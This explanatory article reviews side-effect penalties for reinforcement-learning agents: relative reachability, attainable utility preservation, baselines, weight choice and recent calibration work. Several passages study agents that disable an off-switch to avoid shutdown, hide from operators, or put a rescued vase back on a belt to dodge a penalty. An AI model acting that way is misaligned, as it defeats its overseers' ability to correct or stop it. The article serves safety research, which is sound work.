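| To the right | 7 | 43 | 0 | 43 |

The agent therefore does 10 points of damage to save two steps worth a total of 2 points. Doing nothing doesn't earn a good hidden score, since standing still for the maximum of 100 steps scores −100.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the visible rewards of these environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the reward well, but they did poorly on the hidden scores where these differed from the rewards. The researchers expected this, because neither agent was trained on the hidden score.

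A designer who has seen the problem can solve this task by adding a cost of 10 for a box in a corner. But each hidden score is specific to its environment, and the next environment may contain a vase instead of a box. Leike and colleagues consider listing every such constraint laborious and brittle, so they look for a general rule against unnecessary change.

### Charging for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, construct such a rule from two parts: a baseline, which is the state to compare with, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. The agent then learns from

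r(s, a) − w · d(x; b)

where x is the state after the action, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation and w is a fixed weight.

The deviation depends on which states the agent can still reach. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor. Without a discount, reach(x, y) is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x.

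A simple measure is unreachability, 1 − reach(x, b), which penalises the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. It also fails on the box task. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but the agent is then on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. This push therefore has a deviation of 1, the same as the irreversible push, so the agent takes the shorter route.

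Relative reachability instead counts how many options the agent has lost:

d(x; b) = (1/n) Σ max( reach(b, y) − reach(x, y), 0 ), summed over all n states y

Suppose the task has 100 possible arrangements of agent and box, and all of them are reachable if the agent does nothing. Suppose 10 remain reachable after the push into the corner and 60 after the push to the right. The table uses no discount, a weight of 10, and a penalty only for the push itself.

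| Push | Reward | Unreachability | Score | Relative reachability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, into the corner | 45 | 1 | 35 | 0.9 | 36 |
| To the right | 43 | 1 | 33 | 0.4 | 39 |

With relative reachability, the agent prefers the safer push at any weight above 4, whereas no weight changes its choice with unreachability. The formula for relative reachability has no term for boxes or corners, so it could also apply to a vase.

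### Preserving the ability to earn other rewards

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with attainable rewards. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent doesn't pursue. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

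penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent learns from

R(s, a) − w · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive for this version.

Suppose the delivery robot could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary rewards if it did nothing, which totals 20. Breaking a vase reduces the second value from 6 to 1, so the scaled penalty is 5/20 = 0.25. Picking up a master key raises the third value from 4 to 9, and the penalty is again 0.25 because the formula counts gains as well as losses.

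Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable reward as well as losses, to discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. If a robot expects its operators to switch it off, hiding from them raises its attainable rewards compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone, such as relative reachability in its original form, would not penalise hiding.

The method was tested on five small grids. In each, the agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for a side effect such as trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. The 30 auxiliary rewards gave each state a random number between 0 and 1, so none was designed to protect anything. The agents still did their tasks and largely avoided the side effects, and as few as five random rewards were enough. However, the version that learned without a model of the environment still disabled the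 off-switch.

Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but the grids they used favor this pattern. Almost any random reward in a world with one movable crate depends on where the crate can go, whereas a random reward in a hospital might depend mostly on the lighting.

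*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, describes a harder test in SafeLife. SafeLife generates large, random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells survive, grow or die by fixed rules. The reward ignores green cells, and a separate score compares their final pattern with the one that would have developed without the agent. The agent with the penalty disturbed fewer green patterns than an ordinary agent did, and still completed its task. SafeLife's worlds are much more varied than the five grids, but they are still simulated boards with simple rules.

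### The choice of baseline

A penalty on change needs a definition of no change. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Possible bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state when the run began | stopping changes that other people cause |
| Inaction | the state if the agent had never acted | undoing its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | the state if the agent had skipped its last action | ignoring delayed harm |

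A sushi restaurant illustrates the starting-state problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline solves this, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. But it creates a problem called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that will otherwise smash it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the deviation is 0.1 per step and 15 steps remain, the penalty for keeping the vase intact totals 1.5w. The agent can avoid most of that penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

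With stepwise inaction, the agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, comparing only the next state misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it also breaks in the new baseline, so the comparison shows no difference.

The off-switch has the same problem. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary reward is for staying on. Disabling the switch at the first step has a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing at that step can still disable the switch at the next. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, it would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for their γ of 0.996.

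Both groups handle delayed effects by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for several further steps. Krakovna and colleagues report that with stepwise inaction and these predictions, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the size of the damage. They tested this on small grids designed to expose these faults, and they acknowledge that other bad incentives may exist.

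One such incentive, to leave a hazard in place, follows from the formulas. Suppose a robot opens a tap to fill a bucket, and the room will flood if the tap stays open. Opening the tap has a large penalty, D, because the prediction includes the flood. Closing it later also has a penalty of about D, because it prevents a flood that would happen if the robot did nothing. Under attainable utility preservation, the total penalty is therefore about 2D if the robot closes the tap and D if it leaves the tap open. If the penalty counts only losses, closing the tap adds no penalty, but it doesn't reduce the total either. The designer would have to put the closed tap into the reward or the cost function, which means listing the hazard after all.

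### Useful change and the weight

Many tasks require irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict constraint against irreversible change would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. They therefore penalize irreversible change instead. The penalty can outweigh the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette.

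This reply depends on w, so Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed weights applies here too. Suppose breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each cause a deviation of 0.2, the omelette earns 10, and the shortcut through the vase saves 1. With any weight between 5 and 50, the robot makes the omelette and leaves the vase intact. If the robot is in a hurry and the shortcut saves 12, no weight works, because a penalty large enough to protect the vase also rules out the omelette.

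Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Their scaling makes a sensible starting weight easy to find. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all auxiliary rewards, so the scaled penalty at that point is exactly 1 and the agent receives 1 − w. If w is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal. In the crate task, the side effect returned when the weight was very small. The procedure works if the first useful behaviour to appear is also safe, which the designer can't confirm without some way to recognise side effects.

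### Warnings and calibrated weights in 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) extends attainable utility preservation from Q-values to any scoring function, and uses observed outcomes to adjust the penalty weight as the system runs. It adjusts the weight with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use past errors to set a threshold with a known error rate. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds for a finite number of observations.

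With this method, the designer chooses a rate of undesirable outcomes instead of a weight that nobody can interpret. This has the same advantages and limits as a budget on an average. But someone or something has to recognise undesirable outcomes to count them. The method adjusts the weight using only the harms that are counted, so an unnoticed harm doesn't raise it.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* makes its agents discover the hazard from experience. They receive a description of the grid, the coordinates and how objects move, but nothing about safety, the hidden score or what makes an action dangerous. The paper also adds text versions of five gridworld problems, set in jobs such as migrating a database, deploying software and handling support tickets.

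A one-bit signal indicates that something was dangerous but not what it was. The designer has less to specify than with a written cost function, because damage is often easier to recognise than to describe in advance. But the source of the signal must still detect the harm, so it can miss a hazard for the same reasons a cost function can. Learning from warnings also works better in a grid that resets after each run than in a live database, where the first mistake may be permanent.

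### Lists and general penalties

A general penalty can catch the unplugged cable in the hospital, provided that the robot can't plug it back in and that the penalty's model includes electrical equipment. A list of specific costs catches it only if somebody thought to include cables. But a list can work better for reversible harm. If the robot bumps into a patient who is hurt for an hour and then recovers, every later state may still be reachable, so undiscounted relative reachability barely penalizes the collision, while a cost of 1 for touching a person penalizes it immediately.

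General penalties also weight all options equally unless the designer sets different weights. Relative reachability averages over states, so losing ten possible positions for a chair counts ten times as much as losing the only state in which a patient's medicine is intact. Weighting the states would fix this, but the designer would then need to know which ones matter.

Computation is another obstacle. A 6 × 6 grid with one box has at most 36 × 35 = 1,260 arrangements of agent and box, which makes about 1.6 million pairs of states to check for reachability. A second, distinguishable box raises the number of pairs to about 1.8 billion. Attainable utility preservation doesn't need to list every state, but it must learn a separate value estimate for each auxiliary reward.

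SafeVLA's earlier object cost and SafeVLA-Bench's limit on moving bystander objects are a partial compromise, since the designer doesn't have to name the vase or the salt shaker. Both take far less computation than reachability, but they cover only movement, and a five-millimetre shift that is trivial for a chair can knock a glass off the edge of a shelf.

A listed cost is better for known hazards because outsiders can check it and the designer can set its budget. The case for a general penalty is strongest where mistakes are permanent and the surroundings are too varied to list. Turner and colleagues expect their method to be compatible with other safe-learning techniques, so a designer could in principle use both, but their experiments don't test the combination. The evidence for general penalties comes mostly from small grids and SafeLife, which is too little to justify dropping a listed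 cost from a robot that works near people.
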